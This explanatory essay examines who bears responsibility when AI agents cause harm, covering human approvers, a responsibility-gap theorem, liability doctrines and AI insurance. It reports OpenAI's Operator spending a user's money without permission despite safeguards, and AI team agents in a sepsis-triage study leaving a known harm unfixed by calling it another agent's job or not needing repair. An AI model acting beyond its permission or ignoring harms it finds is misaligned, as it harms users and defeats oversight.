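In another version, participants set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action one at a time. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan can't say which feature of the design caused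 this, but people who write their own rules may not be well protected by them.

Nobody approves the 360 payments that the software lets through, so the bank needs to name someone who is responsible for how the software selects which requests need approval.

### The moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

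Htin applies the idea to the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian whom its automated system had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver chose to watch television on duty and so bears some blame. But people who passively monitor a mostly reliable machine tend to lose attention, and a company that creates such a job can expect this. Blaming only the driver does not change how the job is designed.

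Observers may be inclined to blame the human approver even when the approval carried little real responsibility. In experiments described in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility for a bad outcome to a person working with an AI system than to a person working with another human.

The bank's own records could encourage this. They contain the approver's name next to the harmful payment but, unless the bank has planned for it, nothing about the other 399 requests that day. The bank should also record the approver's workload, the time they spent and what their screen displayed. An investigator could then tell whether the approver was careless or had a job no one could do properly.

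### Presence and the Learned Hand formula

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. They object that such frameworks include little about whether people can realistically do this at each decision. Htin argues similarly that, in negligence cases, putting a person in the loop shouldn't count as reasonable care if the person can't do the job.

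The argument uses the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

When a precaution removes only part of the risk, its cost should be compared with the loss it would prevent. In the bank's example, 0.2 harmful payments get through each day at a loss of 60 units each, so the expected loss is 12 units a day. Suppose a second employee took half the requests, giving each approver 144 seconds per request, and this raised the share of harmful payments caught from a half to three quarters. The expected loss would fall to 6 units a day, so hiring the employee would prevent 6 units of loss a day. If the employee costs 4 units a day, the bank is negligent not to hire one. If the employee costs 10, it isn't, but it may still be negligent for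 omitting a cheaper precaution, such as delaying payments to newly changed accounts.

Used this way, the formula focuses on what the bank could have changed, and the presence of an approver matters very little. It also protects approvers from impossible demands. Htin describes a hospital that uses AI to detect tumours from patterns in scans that no doctor can see. The doctor can't verify the result, so the burden of doing so is effectively infinite and the doctor isn't negligent for failing. The victim would need a claim against someone else.

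Htin therefore proposes that a company deploying an AI system should have to design the human role around what people can do and train them for the system's failures. If an AI system caused unexplained harm, the law would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer could prove it had followed a recognised risk management process. Courts may not adopt these proposals. The presumption could also recreate the original problem, because a developer could complete the paperwork for a recognised standard as mechanically as a tired person approves an AI system's actions.

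The calculation depends on numbers that few institutions have. Htin wants mandatory reporting of failures so that courts and insurers can estimate P. Until then, a bank can at least measure its approvers' workloads and catch rates. A bank that never tried would have a weak claim to ignorance.

### Why a named approver is still worth having

The bank still has reason to keep its approver if no automated check would do better, since catching half of the harmful payments is far better than catching none. Even in Anthropic's study, the testers stopped six dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

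Experts can do considerably better. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. They usually identified these errors, and doctors working with the AI made fewer errors overall. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising an agent on websites designed to manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, partly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, they also paid less attention to anything outside the agent's chosen path.

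An approver is also useful after a failure. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor who can explain to a forum what happened. The approver can tell an investigator how many requests were waiting, what the screen left out and whether a manager had complained about delays. A victim who had only the software's logs would learn much less about how the bank runs its payments. The bank can have the approver give this account without treating the approver's signature as an admission of fault.

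### Interfaces, rotation and second approvers

Better interfaces help most when the approver lacks information. A payment screen can highlight that the account number changed last week, and a coding agent can list the files that a command will delete. Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

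According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A different approach is to make the approver form a view before seeing the AI's advice. Htin gives the example of a judge who must enter reasons for a sentence before seeing the AI's risk score. This takes time, so it suits a few important decisions better than 400 routine ones.

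Rotating approvers addresses fatigue, but the testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so replacing them every few minutes would still have left most of those commands undetected. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining rotation with measures to preserve people's skills, because people who only supervise gradually lose the expertise that good supervision requires. A payment approver, for example, might spend some days investigating disputed payments by hand.

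Planted tests could help keep approvers alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Raising the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the test images on which participants received feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. A bank that planted many fake frauds could therefore expect its approvers to stop more genuine payments too.

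A second approver looks powerful on paper. If each catches half of the harmful requests independently and either can block a payment, only a quarter get through, or one every ten days in the bank's example. The rule for combining their views matters. With majority voting, extra reviewers can make things worse. If each of three reviewers has probability *p* of being right about a harmful case, the majority is right with probability

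*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half (and above zero). Epping and colleagues found this pattern with the rare cancerous cells, where groups of seven missed more than individuals did. Letting any one reviewer block the payment avoids this problem but stops more good payments.

It is also hard to make approvers independent of each other. Each may check less carefully because the other is there, and both may rely on the same misleading evidence. A forged confirmation sent from the supplier's hacked mailbox will look as convincing to the second approver as to the first. A second approver who calls a contact they already know at the supplier is much more likely to catch the fraud. No number of approvers can catch a problem that arises after the money is sent, such as the supplier going bankrupt the following week.

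## Dividing responsibility among people and AI agents

An approver is often one of several contributors to a payment. Suppose one AI agent at the bank assesses invoices and another uses its findings to schedule payments. The approver accepts or rejects the schedule, and those decisions feed back into the first agent's assessments. When a harmful payment gets through, the bank might want to divide the responsibility among all three. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that for some groups like this, no acceptable division exists. If this is right, drafting better agreements in advance won't solve the problem for those groups.

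### Four requirements for a division

In the theorem, each member *i* of a group has a share of the responsibility, *rᵢ*, a causal effect, *cᵢ*, and foresight, *fᵢ*. Causal effect is how much the member's action changed the probability of the outcome, compared with an alternative action. Foresight is the probability of the outcome given what the member did and what it knew at the time. An acceptable division of responsibility has to meet four requirements.

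| Requirement | In symbols | What it means for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | If *rᵢ* > 0, then *cᵢ* > 0 | The approver can bear a share only if the approver's decision affected the chance of the harm |
| Foreseeability bound | *rᵢ* ≤ *fᵢ* | If the harm had a probability of 0.19 given what the approver knew, the approver bears at most 19% |
| Non-vacuity | *rᵢ* ≥ τ for at least one member | The bank can't spread responsibility so thinly that every share is below a minimum, τ |
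| Completeness | All the shares add up to 1 | Someone bears every part of the responsibility |

Tibebu and Shemtaga base the foreseeability bound partly on the principle that "ought implies can". They defend completeness by arguing that unassigned responsibility is a failure of governance.

### The loop and its threshold

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence each other, as the approver and the two agents do. It uses two measures of an AI agent's autonomy, each running from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the proportion of the agent's actions that its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's.

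If both agents score 0.9 on both measures, then in the model each agent follows the human's policy a tenth of the time. The other members can predict that part of its behaviour, but only a tenth of the rest. The predictable part is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is 1 minus the product of the two scores (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. Attributability excludes everyone else from responsibility for them.
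2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict what the AI agents will do, so no member's foresight exceeds 0.19. This includes the AI agents, since each has to predict how the others will respond to it.
3. The foreseeability bound limits each share to 0.19, so the three members together can bear at most 0.57.
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. The remaining 0.43 cannot go to anyone.

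For a loop of *n* members in which the least autonomous AI agent has a product of *a*, the shares can add up to 1 only if *n*(1 − *a*) ≥ 1. The threshold for *a* is therefore

1 − 1/*n*

With three members it is about 0.667, and the bank's 0.81 is well above it.

The approver is the only person among the three members and bears at most 0.19 of the responsibility, out of the group's total of 0.57. The other 0.38 falls on two software agents, which can't legally owe anyone money.

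Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that audits and oversight boards can't close the gap, because they don't change what anyone can foresee. Making the agents more transparent can close it, but only by lowering their epistemic autonomy. Reducing that autonomy from 0.9 to 0.74 would bring the product to 0.666, just under the threshold.

The bank could also break the loop by having the agents propose, the approver decide, and the agents wait until the next round to adapt to that decision. The theorem doesn't apply to a one-way process like this. The 60-unit payment in the earlier sections follows this pattern, so even if the theorem is correct, it is no reason to avoid naming responsible parties for that payment.

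### Three thousand synthetic cases

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups, each with five people and five AI agents. They varied how densely the members were connected and assigned the autonomy scores at random. Responsibility went unassigned in every group above the threshold and in none below it.

This result was guaranteed because the researchers calculated the unassigned part as 1 − *n*(1 − *a*), which is positive exactly when *a* is above 1 − 1/*n*. The test could have exposed a programming error, but it couldn't have shown that the requirements were unreasonable or that real agents differ from the model. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments check only internal consistency and that the next step is to estimate autonomy in systems that companies use.

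Its worked examples, which also use invented figures, include a hospital system whose lowest product is 0.175, far below the threshold for three members. A trading firm at 0.621 is close to the threshold. Raising the autonomy of the firm's agents until the product reaches 0.70 would leave 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

### Problems with the foresight ceiling

The cap of 0.19 assumes that an unpredictable agent makes every outcome unlikely. Suppose the loop alone determines whether a payment goes out, and the payment goes out half the time. However unpredictable the agents are, a member who knows this gives "sent" and "held" a probability of 0.5 each. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't both be below 0.19. The bank could then assign each member a third of the responsibility for either outcome. This meets all four requirements as long as every member has some effect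 on the outcome and τ is no more than a third, even though the product is still 0.81. The theorem as stated is therefore false. A looser bound in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's usual frequency, which would allow for this case, but the main proof omits that frequency.

Responsibility can still go unassigned when an outcome is unlikely, but this has little to do with the agents' autonomy. If a driver runs a red light knowing there is a 5% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, the foreseeability bound limits the driver's share of responsibility to 5% and leaves 95% unassigned, even though no AI or loop is involved. Most people would consider the driver fully responsible. A low probability can make a risk reasonable to take, but it doesn't reduce the responsibility of someone who took it unreasonably.

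The driver's case also undermines the paper's claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. The proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. If 1 payment in 1,000 is harmful and nobody has a particular reason to be suspicious, the foresight of three members adds up to 0.003.

Oddly, the threshold would also let the bank make a loop count as more accountable by adding people who understand it no better than its current members. With a cap of 0.19 each, three members can't bear the whole responsibility, but six can, since 6 × 0.19 = 1.14.

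The way the model applies attributability causes more trouble than attributability itself. The proof relies on outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, which excludes the manager who set up the loop and the company that built the agents. But a manager who could have imposed a lower payment cap, and didn't, affected the outcome. The manager and the company may also have been better able than the approver to foresee at least the general kind of failure.

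Completeness is also questionable, because some harms are partly due to bad luck. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version in which the shares need only add up to a fraction γ of the responsibility, which raises the threshold to 1 − γ/*n*. If the bank accepted a division that covered half the responsibility, the threshold for three members would be 0.833, and the loop with a product of 0.81 would pass.

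Responsibility may not come in a fixed amount. If two people push a parked car off a cliff, neither can claim to be only half to blame. Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many agents responsible for the same harm.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) proposes a rule that avoids several of these problems. Foreseeability is a yes-or-no test of whether a reasonably informed party in that role should have anticipated the harm. If so, the party's share is proportional to how much it raised the probability of the harm. Suppose the supplier's faulty agent raised the chance of a harmful payment by 40 percentage points, the approver's mistake raised it by 20, and both should have foreseen the harm. The supplier's share would be twice the approver's. Only people and companies bear shares, not software, and each answers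 for the components it built or runs.

Any remaining responsibility goes to an institution, so the total is 1 by definition, but the rule doesn't determine how large the remainder should be. Hu and colleagues hold the institution responsible only if it had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to. If no institution failed in this way, nobody bears the remainder, even though the rule assigns it to an institution.

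### Naming a payer without dividing the blame

A customer who has lost 60 units mainly needs someone to pay. The law can often arrange that without fully dividing responsibility, because a payer doesn't have to meet all four requirements.

Even under strict liability, a claimant has to show that the defendant, or its product or activity, caused the harm. Some strict liability rules exclude wholly unforeseeable kinds of harm, but none scales the damages by the probability that the defendant assigned to the harm. If such a rule covered the bank's payments, the bank would owe the full 60 units even if it had put the chance of the error at 1 in 1,000.

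Joint and several liability applies when several parties are liable for one harm that a court can't sensibly split. The claimant can collect the entire loss from any of them, and the one who pays can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a court holds the bank, the agents' supplier and a data provider liable for the 60 units, with shares of 30, 18 and 12. If each owed only its own share and the supplier couldn't pay, the customer would be 18 units short. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect all 60 from the bank, and the bank bears the risk that the supplier can't pay its 18.

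| Requirement | Strict liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Kept | Usually kept for each defendant |
| Foresight as a ceiling | Dropped | Dropped, although a negligence claim still requires foreseeable harm |
| A significant share for someone | Met, because the payer owes the whole loss | Met, because each defendant can owe the whole loss |
| Shares that add up to 1 | Unnecessary with a single payer | Dropped, because three defendants can each owe 100% |

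Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of completeness, arguing that it shows the law rejects partial allocation. The doctrine does show that courts want victims to recover in full, but it achieves this by making each party liable for the whole loss, so that victims don't have to wait for an exact division of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite it as a precedent for distributed accountability, which seems a better use of it.

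An institution can use the same idea in advance. If the bank promises customers a full refund and settles its suppliers' contributions separately, the negotiations over 18 or 12 units can take months without delaying the refund. The payer need not even have contributed to the error, since an insurer or a parent company can make the promise. Without such a promise, a court might not apply joint and several liability, because the rule varies by jurisdiction.

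The bank shouldn't treat blame the same way. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that an institution with highly autonomous agents can always assign all the responsibility by designating a human overseer, if it no longer requires that the overseer caused the harm and could have foreseen it. There is little wrong with this when the responsible party is a company that has agreed to pay and can afford it, but holding an employee responsible for harm they neither caused nor could have foreseen recreates the moral crumple zone.

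### Whether a gap in blame matters

Paying the customer doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the responsibility gap is a set of four problems. Tibebu and Shemtaga list these as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, none of which a refund closes.

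Matthias, whose lift example appeared earlier, thinks the gap is real. Two other philosophers have given reasons it might matter. Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it (recounted in Königs 2022, *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*). On this view, killing people with autonomous weapons when nobody can answer for it would deny them a minimum of respect. Danaher (2016) described a "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone punished for a harm but nobody is an appropriate target, and worried that this would damage trust in the legal system.

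Königs doubts that responsibility gaps arise often, or matter much if they do. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy doesn't excuse her, because she was careless. A gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to specify when that happens. He also argues that these gaps wouldn't encourage bad behaviour, since careless people would still face blame, damages and punishment.

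He answers Sparrow separately, arguing that people can show respect for the dead in other ways and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, respect for civilians might even be a reason to use them.

Königs's argument is persuasive for many irreversible actions. A bank that lets an agent release instant payments knows it can't recall them. If it installed no check, or gave its approver 72 seconds per request without measuring how many errors got through, it was careless and there is someone to blame. But sometimes everyone takes reasonable care and harm happens anyway. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept that nobody is to blame for some harms. They argue that blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators, but that the more important task is to build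 machines with a morally acceptable level of risk.

The argument is weaker when many people are involved. Königs gives his vehicle a single engineer to set aside the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute to an outcome. The problem is older than AI. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy. In such an organisation, each employee's lapse may seem too small to account for the disaster, even though the organisation as a whole was plainly at fault. A bank with several AI agents, suppliers and approvers could easily end up in the same position.

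Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that Königs can't accept that gaps exist and also treat them as harmless, because the word "gap" implies that something is missing. This is partly a dispute about words. Königs defines a gap as a case where no one is blameworthy because of a machine's autonomy, whether or not anyone minds, and his position is consistent on that definition. But Danaher's worry that people who want someone to blame may settle on the approver, fairly or not, doesn't depend on how a gap is defined.

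Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs someone, and sparing people the burden of choosing may be a benefit. This argument could apply to a hospital deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator, but it is much harder to apply to a misdirected payment, where a good outcome was available.

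### Taking responsibility beforehand

Someone can have a duty to respond to a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga associate Tigard with "corrective" responsibility, which concerns what people should do next rather than what they did.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts, for much the same reasons as Matthias, that often no human being is blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for their systems because their own agency is specially connected to what the systems do. Similarly, if a normally gentle dog bites a visitor, the owner may have done nothing wrong but would be behaving badly if they shrugged and walked away.

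Goetze criticises legal liability schemes as "workarounds" because they can assign responsibility to someone without explaining why that person should have it, so the choice looks arbitrary. The same criticism applies to a bank that names a responsible party just to complete a form. The choice is less arbitrary if the bank can give a reason. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* suggests earlier control over the situation and an expectation of personal benefit. Both are reasons to assign responsibility to the managers who chose to use the agents and expected to save money, rather than to an approver who had no say in that decision.

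Suppose the bank's head of payments agrees in advance to take responsibility for failures of the loop. After a harmful payment, that person would explain what happened, apologise to the customer and see that the bank changed the process. None of this requires a share of blame, so it remains possible when the members' shares don't add up to 1. But if the person accepts responsibility for everything in advance and has no power to change the agents or their limits, they may only be volunteering to be the scapegoat.

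Another option is to hold the AI agent itself responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose that the law could give some agents particular legal duties without deciding whether they are conscious or rational. They cite maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds. The proposal is most useful for agents with no identifiable owner. The bank's agents have an owner the customer can easily find, and making the agents liable instead of the bank could leave the customer worse off.

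### Naming a safety lead in a team of agents

Assigning responsibility beforehand can also prevent harm by changing how the members of a group behave. Psychologists have long studied the diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act on a problem when others who could deal with it are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents have the same weakness.

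In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.

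In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The teams usually caught fewer cases than the single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Members of a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Those who did discover the problem were less likely to fix it. Some decided that fixing it was another agent's job, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some ignored it. Each agent had reason to stay within its own task, since agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm, but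 as a result none took responsibility for the program as a whole.

The researchers then tried different ways of assigning responsibility:

- Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help.
- Requiring agents to report safety concerns to the project manager did not reliably help either, and nor did having them review each other's work.
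- Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average across the five models.
- Having the project manager write a safety specification for the team raised it by 15 points.
- Combining the safety lead with the specification raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable approach.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between models. The safety lead alone raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but made practically no difference with Opus 4.1.

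Diffusion of responsibility explains much of the sepsis result. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This does not prove the cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

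The explanation fits a second task less well. The agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, by about 12 points on average, but the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, which was not statistically significant. Naming a safety lead raised scores by less than 2 points, and combining the lead with the specification raised them by between 8 and 9. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead brought teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's score for ethical conduct.

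All the models were Anthropic's, and none of the tasks involved committing an irreversible act. Higher scores also had a drawback, because a program that catches more sepsis cases usually treats more patients who don't have it. But the comparison between telling everyone they are responsible and telling one agent with the power to act is still useful for designing a payment process. In the bank's loop, the assessing agent may find a payee's account suspicious but leave it for the approver to notice, while the approver assumes that the agent has checked. The bank could explicitly give one of them the task of judging the payment as a whole and the authority to stop it.

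## Covering losses that exceed the responsible party's means

Agreeing in advance on who will pay helps only if that party has the money. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards to stop it from taking irreversible actions on its own. Almost any company could refund that amount, but an agent that disabled a power grid could cause losses many times larger than the wealth of the company running it.

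### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that this changes behaviour before any accident. Someone with $30,000 treats the risk of owing $100,000 like the risk of owing $30,000, because either debt would take everything they have.

Suppose a firm worth $100 million runs an AI agent that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss this year. The expected loss is $1 million, so a precaution that halved the chance would be worth $500,000 to society. But the firm can't lose more than $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000, and halving the chance is worth $5,000 to it. If the precaution costs $50,000, the firm rejects it, even though the benefit to society is ten times the cost.

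The firm has even less reason to limit the size of the loss. A backup system that cut the possible loss from $10 billion to $1 billion would save society $900,000 on average but save the firm nothing, since either loss would bankrupt it. An essay in Noema applies this reasoning to an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed the coverage of any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

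Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. The precaution would save the firm its whole expected loss of $10,000 instead of half of it. The firm would buy a precaution costing $8,000, which it would reject under strict liability, but still refuse the one costing $50,000.

Compensation and deterrence both fail in this example. The victims receive one cent for every dollar they lose, and the firm rejects a worthwhile precaution. Fixing one failure may not improve the other. Haykel describes no-fault schemes, which pay victims without establishing who was to blame. If a taxpayer-funded scheme of this kind paid the remaining $9.9 billion, the victims would recover their losses, but the firm would still gain only $5,000 by halving the risk.

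The model leaves out whatever managers care about besides the firm's money, such as their reputations and the safety of other people. Shavell notes that the fear of prison could also make people careful when the fear of damages doesn't. Most proposed remedies, though, are meant to restore the financial motive.

### Required capital

The law could bar firms from running dangerous agents unless they hold a minimum amount of capital. In the example, the firm would buy the $50,000 precaution once it had $1 billion to lose, because halving a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion is worth $50,000. Requiring less capital than the full $10 billion loss can therefore still improve a firm's decisions, but a firm with $1 billion would leave victims $9 billion short.

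Shavell (2005) proves in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best asset requirement in his model is always lower than the possible harm. People who own slightly less than the possible harm have almost the right incentives, so excluding them prevents very little harm and stops some worthwhile activity.

Any requirement excludes some parties who should be allowed to operate. If the agent produced $5 million of benefits a year against an expected loss of $1 million, society would benefit if the firm ran it, but a $1 billion requirement would shut the firm out. In Shavell's model, the requirement also doesn't make the parties who meet it more careful. Owners can also shield assets from liability, for example by running the agent through a subsidiary with little money. Making the parent company liable too can help if it has assets at stake and can control what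 the subsidiary does.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a firm pay for losses larger than its assets. Before the insurer's costs and profit, full cover for the $10 billion loss would cost $1 million a year. If the insurer can see that the firm has taken the precaution, it can halve the premium, so the firm saves $500,000 by spending $50,000. Even $2 billion of cover would make the precaution worth taking, since the premium would fall from $200,000 to $100,000.

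Few firms in this position would buy the insurance voluntarily because, as Shavell explains, part of the premium pays for losses that the buyer would otherwise leave to the victims. That part makes up 99% of this firm's premium.

If the insurer can't observe the precaution, compulsory insurance can make the firm less careful. The premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and an accident no longer costs it even its own $100 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The utility might skip extra inspections it would have paid for if its own money had been at risk. Insurance therefore suits precautions that an outsider can verify. An insurer could easily confirm that deletions wait 48 hours or that only the check holds the payment credentials, but would find it harder to tell how carefully an approver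 reads each request.

### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

A requirement to buy insurance also depends on someone selling it. Ordinary business policies have covered many AI losses because their wording didn't mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that this coverage is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. These policies cover businesses against claims by outsiders for injury and damage.

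Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

| ISO form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

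The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create text, images, code or other content, so it would probably apply to most agents built on language models. Personal and advertising injury usually includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. An agent that published a customer's secret could therefore leave its owner without cover under either of the first two forms.

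The exclusions matter less for a mistaken payment because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses. A bank would instead claim on its errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which covers professional mistakes. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are becoming more common in those policies too.

The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies may still cover business interruption involving AI, and that directors' and officers' policies may cover claims that a company exaggerated what its AI could do. Fenwick, another law firm, notes that some insurers now explicitly cover AI, though exclusions are more common.

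Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use the ISO exclusions. Jergler reported in July that filings with state regulators were increasing, but that actual use might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A bank that counts a policy towards its recovery capacity should therefore reread the wording at every renewal.

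Lyons compares the situation with hacking losses twenty years ago, which insurers excluded from ordinary policies before building a large market in separate cyber insurance. AI may follow the same path. However, insurers have little history of AI losses to set prices from, and one AI error can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit.

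### Many policies and one common shock

Insurers usually manage uncertainty by selling many policies. If failures among 10,000 agents are independent, the number in a year will be close to the average, and the insurer can set premiums accordingly. A common shock removes this advantage because it makes many agents fail together.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a result about a fleet of agents built on the same model. Each agent has its own independent losses, averaging μ, and there is also a probability *p* of a shock that costs *M* per agent across the whole fleet. They calculate the average loss per agent in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of years. As the fleet grows, this figure approaches

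*Mp*/(1 − τ) + μ

where 1 − τ is the share of years that counts as the worst. (The formula applies when *p* is no larger than that share.) The number of agents doesn't appear in it, so adding agents can't push the figure below this floor.

Suppose independent losses average 1 unit per agent per year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a shock that costs 100 units per agent. The expected annual loss is 2 units per agent. In the worst 5% of years, the average loss is 100 × 0.01/0.05 + 1, or 21 units per agent, and it stays near 21 whether there are 10,000 agents or a million. Without the shock, the average loss in the worst 5% of years would fall towards 1 unit per agent as the number of agents grew.

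An insurer that charged 3 units per agent could still be unable to pay its claims after a shock. With 10,000 agents, it would collect 30,000 units a year and pay out about 10,000 in a normal year. In a year with a shock, it would owe about 1,010,000. Starting with no reserves and earning no interest, it would need 49 years without a shock to save enough, and the chance of a shock in that time is about 39%. Dividing the cover among many small insurers wouldn't help if they all insured agents with the same fault, because they would all face claims in the same year.

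Reducing the number of exposed agents helps. If half of the agents were immune to the shock, the figure for the worst 5% of years would fall from 21 to 11. Moving half of them to a second model with its own independent 1% chance of a shock would leave the figure at 21, because bad years would be half as severe but about twice as common. However, the insurer would rarely face the full loss, since both models would have to fail in the same year.

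Using different AI models may not be enough if the agents react to one another. In an extension of the paper's model, each agent's loss also rises with the average loss of the others. If half of that average passes through to each agent, the fleet's average loss doubles. Nagaraj and Lee also show that if agents copy each other more under stress, a common risk can arise even when every agent runs on a different AI model.

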